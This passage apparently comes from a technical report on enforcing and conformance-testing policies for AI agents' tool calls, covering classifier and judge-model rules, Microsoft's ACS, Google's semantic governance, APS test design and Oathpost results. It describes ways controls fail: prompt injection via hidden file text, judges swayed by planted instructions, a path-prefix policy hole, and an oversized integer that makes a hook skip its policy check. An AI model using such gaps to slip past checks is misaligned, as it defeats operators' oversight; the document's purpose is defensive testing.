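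The tool's maker could supply some of this information. MCP servers already publish the names and types of each tool's arguments, and can label a tool as read-only or destructive. But a careless or malicious server operator can mislabel a tool, so a company should confirm these labels before a rule relies on them.

Software can at least detect a mismatch. NOMOS compares the arguments each rule reads with those the tool accepts, without using a model or a solver. Tiffany and colleagues note that such a check would have caught their misnamed parameter. The check doesn't help with tools that no rule mentions, so the company has to deny any tool missing from its catalogue. That keeps gmail.send blocked until someone fills in its column.

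## What happens when a rule needs a model's judgement?

A catalogue of tools and arguments helps only with rules about things a program can look up. Suppose the company lets its mail assistant write to customers, provided no email promises them compensation. Such a promise can be worded in many ways, and no argument of send_email records whether the body contains one. Many input and output rules, such as "refuse coercive requests" or "give no medical advice", have the same difficulty. These are judged rules, meaning a classifier or language model decides whether the condition holds.

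A model can supply a finding for a fixed rule to act on, or it can make the decision itself. ACS is built around fixed rules that use such findings, while Google sells a service in which the model decides.

### A classifier's finding and a fixed rule

In ACS, a company declares each source of findings, called an annotator, in its policy file, along with the interception points that use it. The Agent Governance Toolkit documents the steps, which for the compensation rule would be:

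1. ACS finds the email's body at a path that the policy file specifies.
2. It passes the body to code belonging to the host, which calls the classifier.
3. It puts the classifier's answer, say a score of 0.92, in the annotations part of the policy input.
4. A Rego rule compares the score with a limit.

The rule itself can be very short:

```rego
verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "promises_compensation"} if {
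    input.annotations.compensation.score >= 0.8
}
```

The limit of 0.8 is in the policy, where the security team can read and change it. The team could also send scores between 0.5 and 0.8 to a manager, or ignore the score when the recipient is a colleague.

Microsoft calls ACS deterministic, and in June Microsoft (2026) listed classifiers and language-model judges under "deterministic control logic". But the same policy file and snapshot guarantee the same verdict only if the classifier also returns the same score. If it scores the same email 0.79 tomorrow, the email goes out. An engineer who wants to replay a disputed decision therefore needs the original score as well as the snapshot.

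### A judge model that decides

Google's semantic governance policies were in preview in November 2026. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, and a language model acts as the judge, applying the rule without translating it into a rule language. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a gateway intercepts the response of the agent's model and sends any proposed tool calls to the judge, together with the rules and the conversation. The judge returns ALLOW or DENY. If it denies a call, the agent receives a message with the reason instead of the tool call.

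The judge checks whether each call complies with the company's rules and whether it fits what the user asked for. The second check is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent with a single rule, that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to example.com addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks the agent when hidden text in a file leads it to try to delete draft documents. The user hadn't asked for any deletion, so the company didn't need to foresee this attack.

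A Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes warns that the service's verdicts "may vary" and recommends trying it in log-only mode first. The judge doesn't look facts up, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, the company should put the date in the agent's instructions. The service examines only tool calls, so it can't enforce "give no medical advice" on an ordinary reply. A judge that reads the conversation also reads any instructions an attacker has planted there, and these could influence its verdict.

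Some of Google's sample rules don't need a judge. One accepts refund requests only up to $80, a limit that Rego or Cedar can check exactly. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows that the judge used 1,859 tokens for one refund check.

Sapien, the research system whose policies describe sequences of tool calls, uses a judge more sparingly. Tiffany and colleagues let a policy include yes/no questions for a model about particular values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The formal policy still limits which tools the agent may call and in what order, so a wrong answer from the judge does less damage.

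### Microsoft's bank-support experiment

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, an article from August 2026, compares prompts, a fixed rule and a classifier in two tests on one agent. The agent, a demonstration built by Microsoft, handled customer support for a bank. Microsoft ran the tests with ASSERT, its open-source testing tool, which turns a written requirement into test cases, runs them against an agent and uses a language model to score the results.

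In the first test, the agent had to verify authorisation before reading or changing sensitive customers' data. The agent already had a working check for deposit accounts, but the developers had added loans, brokerage accounts and client records later, and these services never called the check. Microsoft ran the same 72 prompts against the original agent, a version with a defensive prompt, and a version with a Rego rule in ACS. The rule used the customer's risk tier, a field that every service supplied.

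The second test covered people who pressure the agent by claiming authority they haven't proved. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and no field distinguished them from legitimate ones. The original agent already had a keyword filter and a prompt stating that authentication is not authorisation. Microsoft compared the original agent on 120 new cases with a version that had a hardened prompt and another that had a classifier connected through ACS.

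| Test | Version of the agent | Forbidden behaviour | Legitimate requests mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, 72 prompts | Original | 8% | 0% |
| | Defensive prompt | 6% | 0% |
| | Rego rule | 0% | 0% |
| Coercion, 120 cases | Original | Above 0% | 27% |
| | Hardened prompt | 0% | 47% |
| | Classifier | 0% | 27% |

In the authorisation test, the defensive prompt made a difference of two prompts out of 72, since 8% is six and 6% is four. The Rego rule's result is more convincing than the small sample suggests, because the rule makes the same comparison every time. However, the published rule treats a customer as "standard" if the record has no risk tier, so it would miss a new service that omits the field, just as the deposit check once missed loans.

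In the coercion test, the classifier was clearly better than the hardened prompt, which stopped the forbidden behaviour but mishandled almost half of the legitimate requests. The agent with the classifier still mishandled more than a quarter of them, because the original agent already did, and few banks would accept that rate.

Both tests used synthetic cases that ASSERT generated, and Microsoft states that the results illustrate a method and don't show how often such failures occur in production. Microsoft also makes both the testing tool and the control that performed best. The scores depend on a model's judgement. Microsoft reports in *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* that its judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80 to 90% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

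### Why the same rule can give different decisions

Two products that follow the same specification and receive the same context will make the same decision under a rule about the recipient's domain. They may decide differently under a rule that needs a model's judgement, because the specification doesn't determine which model each product uses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen text for violations, in eight subject areas and found that their strengths differed by area. A bank and a hospital could therefore both choose well and use different classifiers.

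Even with one model, the wording of a policy can affect the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judge models recorded agent runs and a written safety policy, then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators confirmed kept its meaning. Among four small models of the kind companies use to save time and money, rewording reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated a prompt. Moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four models. A company could easily do that while copying a policy into another vendor's template.

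A much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, had no such excess, so better judges may largely solve the wording problem. But they cost more and take longer, which matters for a check that runs before every tool call.

Repeating a check can also change the answer. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that when a guard model reasons before deciding, sampling its reasoning again changes the majority verdict on about 5% of inputs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that a judge with a fixed version changed its verdict 21.2% of the time when it compared two chat models' answers a second time. The two chat models were almost equally good, so many of those comparisons were close. Verdicts on clear policy violations should be steadier.

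A model's judgements may change most when its vendor updates it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, and the new Gemma model was perhaps slightly stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score as each other, although its written assessment of each was specific and sensible. In essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it tested changed how severe a judge was, with some making it stricter and others more lenient.

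None of these judges was enforcing an agent policy, but the compensation rule would be vulnerable to the same kind of change. Even with an identical policy file, the rule would block almost nothing if an updated classifier scored nearly every email 0.7, and almost everything if it scored them 0.85. A company can delay this by staying on one version of the classifier, but it has to update if the vendor withdraws that version.

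### Three ways a standard could treat judged rules

A standard could leave the model's judgement outside conformance and test only the fixed part of the rule. For example, if the score is 0.92 and the limit is 0.8, every product must deny the call, and an exact test vector can check that. Such tests are easy to run and give clear results. But a product with a useless classifier would pass, and a buyer might assume that a conforming product is good at detecting coercion. For a service like Google's, where the model makes the whole decision, the tests could check little more than whether the gateway enforces a denial.

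**A specification could standardize the interface but not the answers.** Suppose the company switches to a classifier that returns the label "unsafe" instead of a score. The score field is then missing, like the confidentiality labels earlier, and a policy that allows calls by default lets every promise of compensation through without an error. Guard models often differ in this way. To compare several of them, *UniGuard* (2026) had to convert their labels to "safe" or "unsafe".

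ACS already specifies where the classifier's output goes. A standard could also define the output's form and scale, and require the log to record which model and version produced it. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that would publish a judge's version, the date of its last audit and how much its verdicts change under rewording. A score of 0.8 could still mean different things for two classifiers, so a company that switches would have to choose a new limit using its own examples. Even so, a standard interface is the most practical starting point, because it would prevent the silent failure in the example without requiring anyone to agree on a definition of coercion first.

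**The standard could require a minimum accuracy on a shared dataset.** Of the three options, only this one would show whether a judged rule works. The standard would have to limit both missed violations and wrongly blocked requests, because a classifier that blocks everything never misses a violation. The dataset would also need agreed answers. If human reviewers disagree on about one case in ten, as Microsoft's did, an error rate below 1% is meaningful only for the cases on which they agree. The borderline cases, where products are most likely to differ, would remain untested.

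### How many cases an accuracy test needs

Suppose a classifier misses a fraction p of violations. The probability that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

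p ≈ 3/n

A classifier that makes no errors in 300 cases therefore has an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 cases without an error. A test that tolerates a few errors has to be longer:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed to show under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630 |

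Microsoft's coercion test was too small for such a claim. Even if all 120 cases had been coercive, a 0% result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.5%. Some of the cases were legitimate requests, so the bound is higher.

These numbers apply to each rule and each kind of error separately. A company with ten judged rules would need about 3,000 violations and 3,000 legitimate requests, and would have to repeat the test whenever the classifier changed. Zhang and Yang propose a smaller first check of about 200 calls. It detects whether a new version gives everything the same score, ranks cases differently, or is only uniformly stricter or more lenient. In the last case, adjusting the limit may be enough. The check can catch a broken update early, but it can't establish an error rate below 1%.

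The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the classifier will meet in use. Three hundred rewordings of ten scenarios provide much less evidence than 300 separate scenarios. Attackers don't choose requests at random, and once they find a wording that the classifier misses, they can use it every time.

### Why a public dataset wears out

A vendor can train its classifier on published test cases, or adjust it until it passes. It may also train on them by accident, because public test cases can end up in the web text that developers use to train models. The classifier may then recognise the test cases without being any better at recognising coercion. Attackers can also read the dataset and avoid the kinds of wording it covers.

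Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence, even if nobody trains on the test cases. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If a vendor tries 14 versions with that error rate, each making different mistakes, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will pass.

The cases also become outdated. Microsoft observes that evaluations go stale quickly as policies and tools change, and as models improve until an old benchmark no longer measures the behaviour that matters. By 2028, every classifier might catch every trick in a coercion dataset from 2026, so a perfect score would no longer distinguish a good product from a poor one.

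A testing organisation could keep most of the cases secret and replace some of them every year. Someone would have to pay for writing and labelling the new cases, and vendors would have to accept results they couldn't reproduce.

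## How can conformance to a policy specification be tested?

Fixed rules are easier to test than rules that require judgment, because each input has one correct result and the test cases can stay public. A claim that a product conforms means little unless it specifies what was tested. A policy file conforms if it has the required structure, a decision point if it returns the decision that the policy implies for each context, and a runtime if it does what the specification requires after each decision.

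Conformance is also separate from usefulness, since an enforcement layer that conforms may still stop agents from finishing their work. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests its enforcement layer for conformance first and starts its benchmark of real agent tasks only when those tests pass, so a good benchmark score can't make up for a conformance failure. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) also separates the two. Its tests start from 237 agent definitions, then tamper with stored files and add forbidden tools to see whether the software rejects them. The paper doesn't treat the results as evidence that developers are better off.

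### A faulty policy or a faulty runtime

An example in the APS draft shows why the policy and the runtime need separate tests. The Agent Policy Specification includes a short TypeScript policy that is meant to confine an agent's file-writing tool to the directory /workspace/output. The main condition is:

```typescript
!path.resolve(target).startsWith("/workspace/output")
```

path.resolve converts the requested path to an absolute path and removes any ".." steps. The policy denies the call if the result doesn't start with the permitted directory, "/workspace/output". This stops /workspace/output/../secrets, which becomes /workspace/secrets. But /workspace/output2/report.txt also starts with "/workspace/output", so the policy lets the agent write to a neighbouring directory. Checking for "/workspace/output/", with the final slash, would prevent this.

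| Path requested | Policy's decision | What the runtime does | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| /workspace/output/report.txt | allow | Writes the file | Nowhere |
| /workspace/output2/report.txt | allow | Writes the file | Policy |
| /etc/passwd | deny | Writes the file | Runtime |
| /workspace/output2/report.txt | allow | Blocks the call | Policy and runtime |

In the last row, the runtime happens to prevent harm, but it breaks the APS rule that an allowed call must go ahead unchanged. A conformance test of this policy must therefore require the write to output2 to succeed. If the test's author put "deny" as the correct result because the policy was obviously meant to block the write, every correct runtime would fail the test.

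A company with a perfectly conforming runtime would still have the hole in its policy. To find it, the company needs its own tests, with expected results based on what it wants rather than on the policy's text. The Agent Governance Toolkit includes an example set of such tests for ACS, with named snapshots and the expected verdict for each. ACS also has a policy type called "test" for testing the runtime. It returns a fixed verdict, so a mistake in a policy can't affect the result.

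### Checking files and decisions

The simplest test compares a policy file with a schema, a formal description of the fields the file may contain. The Agent Identity Protocol, the draft for tool calls over MCP, tells developers to do this before they run anything else. A schema catches a misspelled name only where it lists every allowed name. The ACS schema lists all eight interception points, so a validator can reject "pre_tool_cal". But the tool catalogue accepts any field, so "clearence: internal" passes, and a rule that reads the tool's clearance finds no value.

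Next come test vectors for the decision point. One for the mail rule could look like this, with the fields for the calling message and the metadata left out:

```yaml
id: mail-outside-address
policy: mail-rule.rego
context:
  tool_name: send_email
  arguments: {recipient: mallory@example.net}
expected:
  decision: deny
```

The test vector is not tied to any programming language or framework, so a small adapter can feed it to any product. The test should compare the decision and any fixed error code exactly, but not the explanation written for people. One of the APS draft's own Rego examples shows why, because it attaches the reason "not in the approved tool list" to every call, including the calls it allows.

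Most of the testing effort should go to unusual inputs, since two engines will rarely disagree about a plain address. Contributors to the Agent Identity Protocol are asked to cover empty strings, null values and Unicode. The protocol's tests require a product to convert variant characters, such as full-width letters, to one standard form before matching them. If a specification does not specify this step, one engine may recognise a disguised tool name that another misses.

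### Did the email really stay unsent?

A test of the mail assistant has to observe the mail function itself, because a logged "deny" doesn't establish that the action didn't happen. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an Internet-Draft, warns against using one label for different events such as sending an instruction, delivering it, enforcing it and achieving its effect.

Two small programs make it possible to test whether a runtime enforces a policy. A stub model replaces the language model and returns a prepared response, such as a request to email mallory@example.net. A real model might decline to make the request, and the test would then pass without checking the runtime's enforcement. A stub tool replaces the mail function and records each call it receives but sends no email. If the policy denies the request and the stub tool still records a call, the runtime has failed.

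Shaw built the test suite for Oathpost, his governance system, on the same principle. The suite tests the real gateway or proxy, with a stub server in place of the protected tool. It records the exact request that the enforcement point sends to the decision point, and the response. It then compares these records with the audit log and with what the caller received, so it never relies only on what the enforcement point reports. Kondoju's suite, for programs that consult an outside verifier, relies on weaker evidence. The program under test must write a marker to a file when it approves an action, so a program that acts without writing the marker could pass.

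The order of events is harder to observe. The Agent Policy Specification requires the runtime to write an audit record before it forwards a call, but two timestamps a fraction of a millisecond apart are poor evidence that it did. Kondoju admits that his test suite has a similar limit. It can't prove that a program saves a one-time code before it approves an action rather than just after.

To check that a runtime saves an audit record before calling a tool, the APS test suite supplies a deliberately slow audit store that takes two seconds to save a record. The runtime fails if the stub tool receives a call during those two seconds. This test works only if the runtime accepts an outside audit store, which APS recommends but doesn't require.

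The test may also expose disagreements over what "write" means. The Agent Policy Specification describes a handler that sends audit records to the monitoring service Langfuse, and tells developers to flush the handler before the program exits so that every record is sent. Some records may therefore still be in memory when the tool runs.

The tester also has to decide which components count as the runtime. The contract requires the runtime to do the masking, but the APS TypeScript engine only returns a redact decision and leaves the masking to an adapter. In a test of the engine alone, a card number would stay unmasked. A conformance claim should therefore name both the engine and the adapter.

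### Breaking the decision point on purpose

Normal runs rarely show what happens when the decision point fails, so a test suite has to cause failures. Kondoju's suite does this with 27 small scripts that replace the verifier, most of which violate one obligation each. One script prints two verdicts, another hangs, and a third prints a valid "allow" and then exits with an error code. The program under test must deny the action in every such case.

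Some of the scripts behave correctly. These matter as much as the broken ones, because without them a program that denied everything would pass every test. Kondoju also requires the program to report why it denied a script, since a correct denial may be luck. For example, if a script floods the program with output and the program reports only unreadable text as the reason, its limit on output size probably doesn't work.

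An APS suite could use the same method in any language. One of the TypeScript packages sends the context to a remote policy server over HTTP and expects a decision back. A test server can replace the policy server and reply with a misspelled decision such as "alow", an empty message or nothing. Schrock adds a subtler failure, a valid decision about a different action. For example, an approval for a $10 payment must not release a $10,000 payment.

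### What a test can't reach

Some products can't run every test. A proxy that can't read attachments can't apply a rule about them, and an ACS adapter that doesn't reach the output point can't mask the final reply. If the suite skips these tests and reports a pass, a buyer will assume protection that doesn't exist.

Before Shaw's suite sends a case, it checks whether the product can express it. If not, the suite reports the case as "not expressible" with a reason code and never counts it as a success. The codes distinguish limits of the product from limits of the test equipment, which a better adapter could remove. A run's overall result is conformant, divergent, incomplete or error. A run that omits a required enforcement location is incomplete unless the tester waives that location by name.

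Schrock makes a related declaration part of conformance. The vendor has to state where the company installs the enforcement point, because that determines whether an agent can go around it. Tests alone can't settle this. They can show that send_email stops at the check, but not that the assistant has no other way of sending mail.

### Eleven tests for the mail assistant

The following tests use the Rego version of the mail rule, which denies by default and allows recipients ending in "@example.com". Tests 7 to 11 use a stub model and a stub mail tool, with APS's default error setting. The third column follows a distinction from *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft. A positive test requires success, and a negative test requires an ordinary denial. A must-fail test contains a defect that must cause the software to refuse to continue.

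| Test | Under test | Kind | Input | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy file | Must-fail | on_error has the value "alow" | The validator rejects the file |
| 2 | Decision point | Positive | Recipient billing@example.com | allow |
| 3 | Decision point | Negative | Recipient mallory@example.net | deny |
| 4 | Decision point | Negative | Recipient billing@example.com.attacker.net | deny |
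| 5 | Decision point | Negative | No recipient | deny |
| 6 | Decision point | Positive | Recipient "mallory@example.net, billing@example.com" | allow, which is a flaw in the rule |
| 7 | Runtime | Negative | The model requests mail to mallory@example.net | The tool receives no call; the caller gets a denial error that names the policy and the interception point |
| 8 | Runtime | Positive | The employee's message contains a card number, and a policy returns redact | The model receives the message with the number masked |
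| 9 | Runtime | Positive | The model requests mail to billing@example.com, with an audit policy and a slow log | The tool receives one call, after the log has saved the record |
| 10 | Runtime | Must-fail | The policy crashes while checking mail to billing@example.com | The tool receives no call; the log has the failure; the caller gets an evaluation error, not a denial error |
| 11 | Runtime | Must-fail | A policy server answers "alow" to the same request | As in test 10 |

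Test 6 belongs in a conformance suite for the same reason as the output2 case, and the company's own policy tests should require the opposite result. Test 11 depends on how one reads the APS draft, which requires a policy server to return a valid decision but doesn't list an unknown word among its examples of failed evaluation. Schrock's draft does list one.

The table leaves out the case where a reply passes through both a masking policy and a blocking policy, because the APS text doesn't yet determine what should happen.

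### Microsoft's levels and claims

Agent Policy Specification's *Implementations* describes a planned test suite for APS that is meant to cover the enforcement contract and work with any programming language. Microsoft's scheme is the most elaborate, but it covers the whole Agent Governance Toolkit, not just ACS. *AGT Conformance* describes nine test files and three levels. The Baseline level covers the policy engine and audit log. Standard adds agents' identities, tool calls over MCP, messages between agents and framework adapters. Advanced adds isolated execution and hardware-protected signing keys.

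Baseline has six requirements:

- The software intercepts every tool call before it runs, with no way around the check.
- The same input and policy always produce the same decision.
- The only decisions are ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER.
- Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that an outsider can detect changes.
- An error during evaluation leads to a denial.
- A lower-level policy can't loosen a denial that it inherits.

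Most of these translate well into tests. The first can be tested only partly, because a test can't try every possible route around the check. The third conflicts with Microsoft's other documents. The five decisions match AARM's, but ACS has warn, escalate and transform, and the toolkit's older engine has audit. Under a literal reading, a product that returns an ACS "warn" fails Baseline.

Microsoft's specification for the older engine marks which behaviour every implementation must have and which is only the default in Microsoft's own program. Without such marks, a test suite can easily turn an incidental behaviour of one program into a requirement for every implementation.

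To claim a level, a developer runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) that adds the product to a public list. The request must link to a passing run and name a contact. A single trial deployment is enough. A company with a private product may show its results to the maintainers in confidence. The rules don't require anyone else to repeat the run. The Advanced level requires more, including hardware measurements and a sample of the log.

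Microsoft's own entries show the weakness of self-declared levels. Its TypeScript and .NET libraries are both listed at Standard, the first with tests for three areas and the second with tests for two. Neither entry includes the audit tests, which even Baseline requires. The list also has four outside implementations, two at Standard and two at Baseline.

An outsider would also have trouble using the tests. They are Python files stored beside Microsoft's packages, and the instructions include installing those packages before running the tests. The page doesn't describe how to connect a program written in another language, such as Java. Test vectors in a plain data format would remove that obstacle.

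### Other suites

The Agent Identity Protocol's test vectors are YAML files that contain a policy, a request and the expected decision, error code and violation flag. A command-line program runs them against any executable. The suite has five levels, from basic lists of allowed tools to human approval, identity tokens and network servers, and each level includes the tests of the one below. The suite checks what a proxy returns, but its published steps don't include a stub tool to confirm that a blocked call did not reach the tool.

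The only product listed as conforming is the project's own proxy, written in Go. Anyone who contributes a test must make sure that this proxy passes it. This keeps broken tests out, but if the proxy implements the specification incorrectly, a correct test that exposes the error can't enter the suite until someone fixes the proxy.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for a gateway between agents and a business application. A machine-readable profile lists the addresses the gateway must offer, the form of its replies and minimum security requirements. A test runner then checks a live deployment using only web requests and an access token. Testing in production is fairly safe because the protocol turns a request to change data into a draft for a person to approve, so a test can request a deletion without deleting anything.

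The published coverage list marks each property as "Covered", "Partial" or "Future". At version 0.1.0, the complete audit trail and protection against repeated requests were both still "Future", so the gateway could pass every existing test while failing to log a denial. Few vendors publish such a list. The banking standards body BIAN, for example, advertises more than 200 tests for its *Agent Governance Protocol*, but the number doesn't show which duties they cover.

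Mih's draft concerns a later stage, when an auditor checks records that several parties have made of an agent's action. He requires two conforming checkers to reach identical results from identical records, and bars them from using a model during the check. The result can include only what can be computed from the records and the declared rules.

For the mail assistant, an auditor's program can compute whether a logged "allow" follows from the logged recipient and the rule. It can't compute whether the employee named in a login record and the person named in an approval are the same until someone defines what counts as a match, such as equal employee numbers. Mih similarly allows a model to suggest new test cases, but the fixed rules must determine each expected result, and the authors must reject any case for which the rules give no answer.

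### Why a second team should write the software

The Python, Node and .NET libraries for Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) all call the same core, written in Rust. The instructions for contributors, in *AGENTS.md*, are to put decision logic in that core first and then expose it through the libraries. The project has shared test cases to check that the libraries agree.

Those tests are useful because comparing the libraries can reveal when one loses a field or changes a large number while passing data to the core. But if the core's programmers misread the specification, all the libraries will make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

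Kondoju's project shows how an outside implementer can help clarify a specification. He maintains two reference programs, in JavaScript and Rust, and both passed the suite. A maintainer of the mcp-use framework then wrote a third in TypeScript from the text alone, which revealed two requirements that were easy to miss. Programs had to report a killed verifier separately from one that exited with an error, and they had to reject denial codes missing from the official list instead of passing them on. Kondoju clarified both passages and added a test. Mih reports greater disagreement between two independently written programs, which agreed on only a minority of the shared vectors. He attributes some of the differences to declared rules and the rest to a condition that neither side had stated.

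APS is a good candidate for the same exercise. Two teams could each write its three checks without seeing the other's code, and would soon run into the open question about masking and blocking. Their answers would improve the draft more than a second library from the same team would. Independent teams could still miss errors if they share a mistaken assumption or use the same helper code.

### What the IETF, Cedar and Kubernetes do

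The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together, as well as widespread successful use, before it grants a specification its highest grade, Internet Standard. It doesn't normally require any implementation for the first grade, Proposed Standard. Requiring two implementations tests whether the specification is complete and clear enough, since teams that share no code can produce matching behavior only if the document gives enough detail. Policy engines don't usually exchange messages with each other, so an equivalent test for an agent policy would give two independent products the same policy file and the same stub model, then compare their decisions and effects.

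Cedar's developers test their code against a mathematical model. *How We Built Cedar* describes a short, executable version of the language written in Lean, which lets a computer check proofs, and a separate production engine written in Rust. The developers proved security properties of the Lean version. To test the Rust engine, they generate random policies and requests and run them through both versions. Any difference is a bug in one or the other. This method found subtle bugs before release. Nobody has to write the expected answers by hand, so it can cover far more cases than a list of test vectors, provided that the generator produces a good variety.

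A model of that kind suits a decision point better than a whole runtime, because a random request can't show whether a tool ran. It could still help with the APS enforcement contract, which has only three checks and five decisions. Writing the contract as a program would force its editors to decide the order of masking and blocking. ACS also has a formal model, written in the language Quint, but its contributor instructions call for testing the model only when Quint is available.

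Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts it, certifies finished Kubernetes products. Under CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance*, a vendor runs a public test suite and submits the results by pull request, and a CNCF reviewer must approve them before the vendor can use the logo. CNCF (2022) describes a bot that checks the submissions and a practice of not letting new parts of the programming interface become stable without conformance tests. The maintainers of a policy specification could likewise reject any new MUST that lacks a test.

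The CNCF also accepts results only for the current Kubernetes release and the two before it, according to Cozystack's *Kubernetes Conformance*. For release 1.35, Cozystack passed the 441 conformance tests, which are drawn from a suite of 7,355, so even a mature project requires every product to pass only a small share of its tests. But most certified products package the same Kubernetes code, so certification shows that a vendor hasn't broken that code, much as the ACS comparison does for Microsoft's libraries. It is weaker evidence that the documentation is complete.

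The CNCF has taken a less strict approach to AI so far. It began certifying platforms for running AI software in November 2025, and CNCF (2026) reported in March that the number of certified platforms had nearly doubled and the requirements had become stricter. According to CNCF's *k8s-ai-conformance*, vendors assess themselves with a checklist and supply evidence for review, and automated tests are planned for 2026. A checklist is a reasonable start for a new programme, but for agent policies it would be a poor substitute for the stub tool, because documentation can't show that a denied call didn't run.

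For a small draft such as APS, a second implementation should come first because it may lead to changes in the specification. If it does, test vectors written earlier would need rewriting. A conformance logo would be premature while the correct test results are still in doubt.

### Planting faults in the software

A test suite can pass a product that violates the specification if no test covers the violation. Testers can check for this by deliberately adding a violation to a conforming product and running the suite again. If the altered product still passes, the suite has a gap.

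Shaw does this in two ways. He introduces faults around the enforcement point, such as forwarding a denied call, refusing an allowed one or dropping the arguments before the policy check. He also makes hundreds of small changes to the source code, such as replacing "equals" with "does not equal" or deleting one condition of a rule. Programmers call each altered copy a mutant. A mutant that passes every test is worth examining because it may reveal a gap in the tests, but some changes have no effect on behaviour, so no test could catch them.

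Mih requires a version of this. For every type of defect that a product must refuse, the suite must include a copy of the software with the check for it removed. If the copy still passes, that type does not count as tested.

The eleven mail tests should respond to planted faults as follows:

| Planted fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| The engine treats "ends with" as "contains" | 4 |
| The runtime runs the tool after a denial | 7 |
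| The runtime drops the recipient before the policy check | 9 |
| The runtime saves the audit record after the call | 9 |
| The runtime lets a call through when the policy crashes | 10 |
| The runtime masks only the first card number in a message | None |

The dropped recipient shows why a suite needs positive tests. The mail rule denies any call without a recipient, so test 7 still passes, but for the wrong reason. Only test 9 fails, because legitimate mail to the billing team no longer goes out. If the runtime dropped the email's subject instead, no decision would change, so to catch the error the suite would have to compare the context that reached the decision point with the model's original request, as Shaw's suite does.

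The last fault gets past all eleven tests because the message in test 8 contains only one card number. A twelfth test, with two card numbers in one message, would catch it.

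## What have tests of policy enforcement found so far?

Only a few groups have published measurements of policy enforcement for agents, and most of them tested software they had built themselves. Conformance tests can show that software applies a policy as written, but not that the policy is right or that every action passes through a check. A company needs all three before it can call an agent safe.

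### One policy in four places

The most detailed results on conformance come from Shaw's November 2026 tests of his governance system, Oathpost, which enforces policy at four locations (library, gateway, proxy and coding-agent hook). All four consult the same decision point, but each uses its own code to describe an action and carry out the decision, and that code can contain errors.

The decision point evaluates every request twice, once with an engine written in Python and once with Open Policy Agent. If the two engines report different rule violations for a request, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision.

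The test suite came with 186 cases, and Shaw generated another 1,360. The generated cases contain inputs that programs often read differently, such as very large numbers, full-width letters and unusual spellings of network addresses. They have no expected answers, so they test only whether both engines and all four locations agree. Six of the supplied cases could run only inside the engines, which left 1,540 to send through the four locations.

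The suite compared the gateway, proxy and hook with the library, and recorded every request that reached the decision point. Whenever one of the three could carry a case and obtained a decision, the outcome was identical to the library's, including the result of every rule and any changes to the arguments. Shaw ran the suite three times, making 1,865 such comparisons each time. The log contained exactly one matching entry per call.

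These results are good evidence that Oathpost's four locations send correct descriptions of actions to the decision point. But all four use the same decision point, much as Microsoft's ACS libraries share one core, so the results don't test whether two vendors' decision points would agree.

### A number that bypassed the policy

Five generated cases set a search tool's result count to an integer of at least 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) in magnitude. The policy allowed at most 100 results. The library, gateway and proxy each obtained a denial from the decision point and logged it. The hook never queried the decision point and logged no denial.

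The cause was a size check. Before the hook consults the decision point, it measures the tool's input by writing it out with a JSON library. That library accepts an integer n only if

−(2^53 − 1) ≤ n ≤ 2^53 − 1

The most common computer format for numbers can represent every integer in this range exactly. The decision point accepts numbers outside the range and applies the policy to them, but the library reports an error. The hook treats any such error as "input too large" and stops, on the mistaken assumption that the decision point would refuse the input too.

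Shaw then ran the hook alone, with a mock decision point that would have denied every call:

| Integer in the request | Setting for failures | Was the decision point consulted? | Hook's answer to the coding agent | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^53 − 1 | Closed or open | Yes | Deny | A logged decision |
| 2^53, 2^63 or 10^30 | Closed | No | Deny | No decision, only a count of refused calls |
| 2^53, 2^63 or 10^30 | Open | No | None | No decision, only a count of missing records |

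Oathpost fails open by default, even for agents whose policy it is supposed to enforce. When a hook returns no decision, the coding agent's own permission settings determine whether the call runs. Shaw didn't test this step with a real coding agent, so the experiment shows that Oathpost failed to stop or log the call, but not that the call would have run.

An attacker who controls the agent could try adding one huge integer to any forbidden call, although some tools would reject an argument they don't expect. Microsoft cited this kind of attack as its reason for always denying a step after an error. None of the 186 supplied cases contained such a number, which is a good reason to add generated cases to any shared set of test vectors.

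### Cases that a location could not carry

The agreement covers only part of the test set. The table shows how many cases the gateway, proxy and hook could each take to a decision:

| Subject of the rule | Cases | Gateway | Proxy | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
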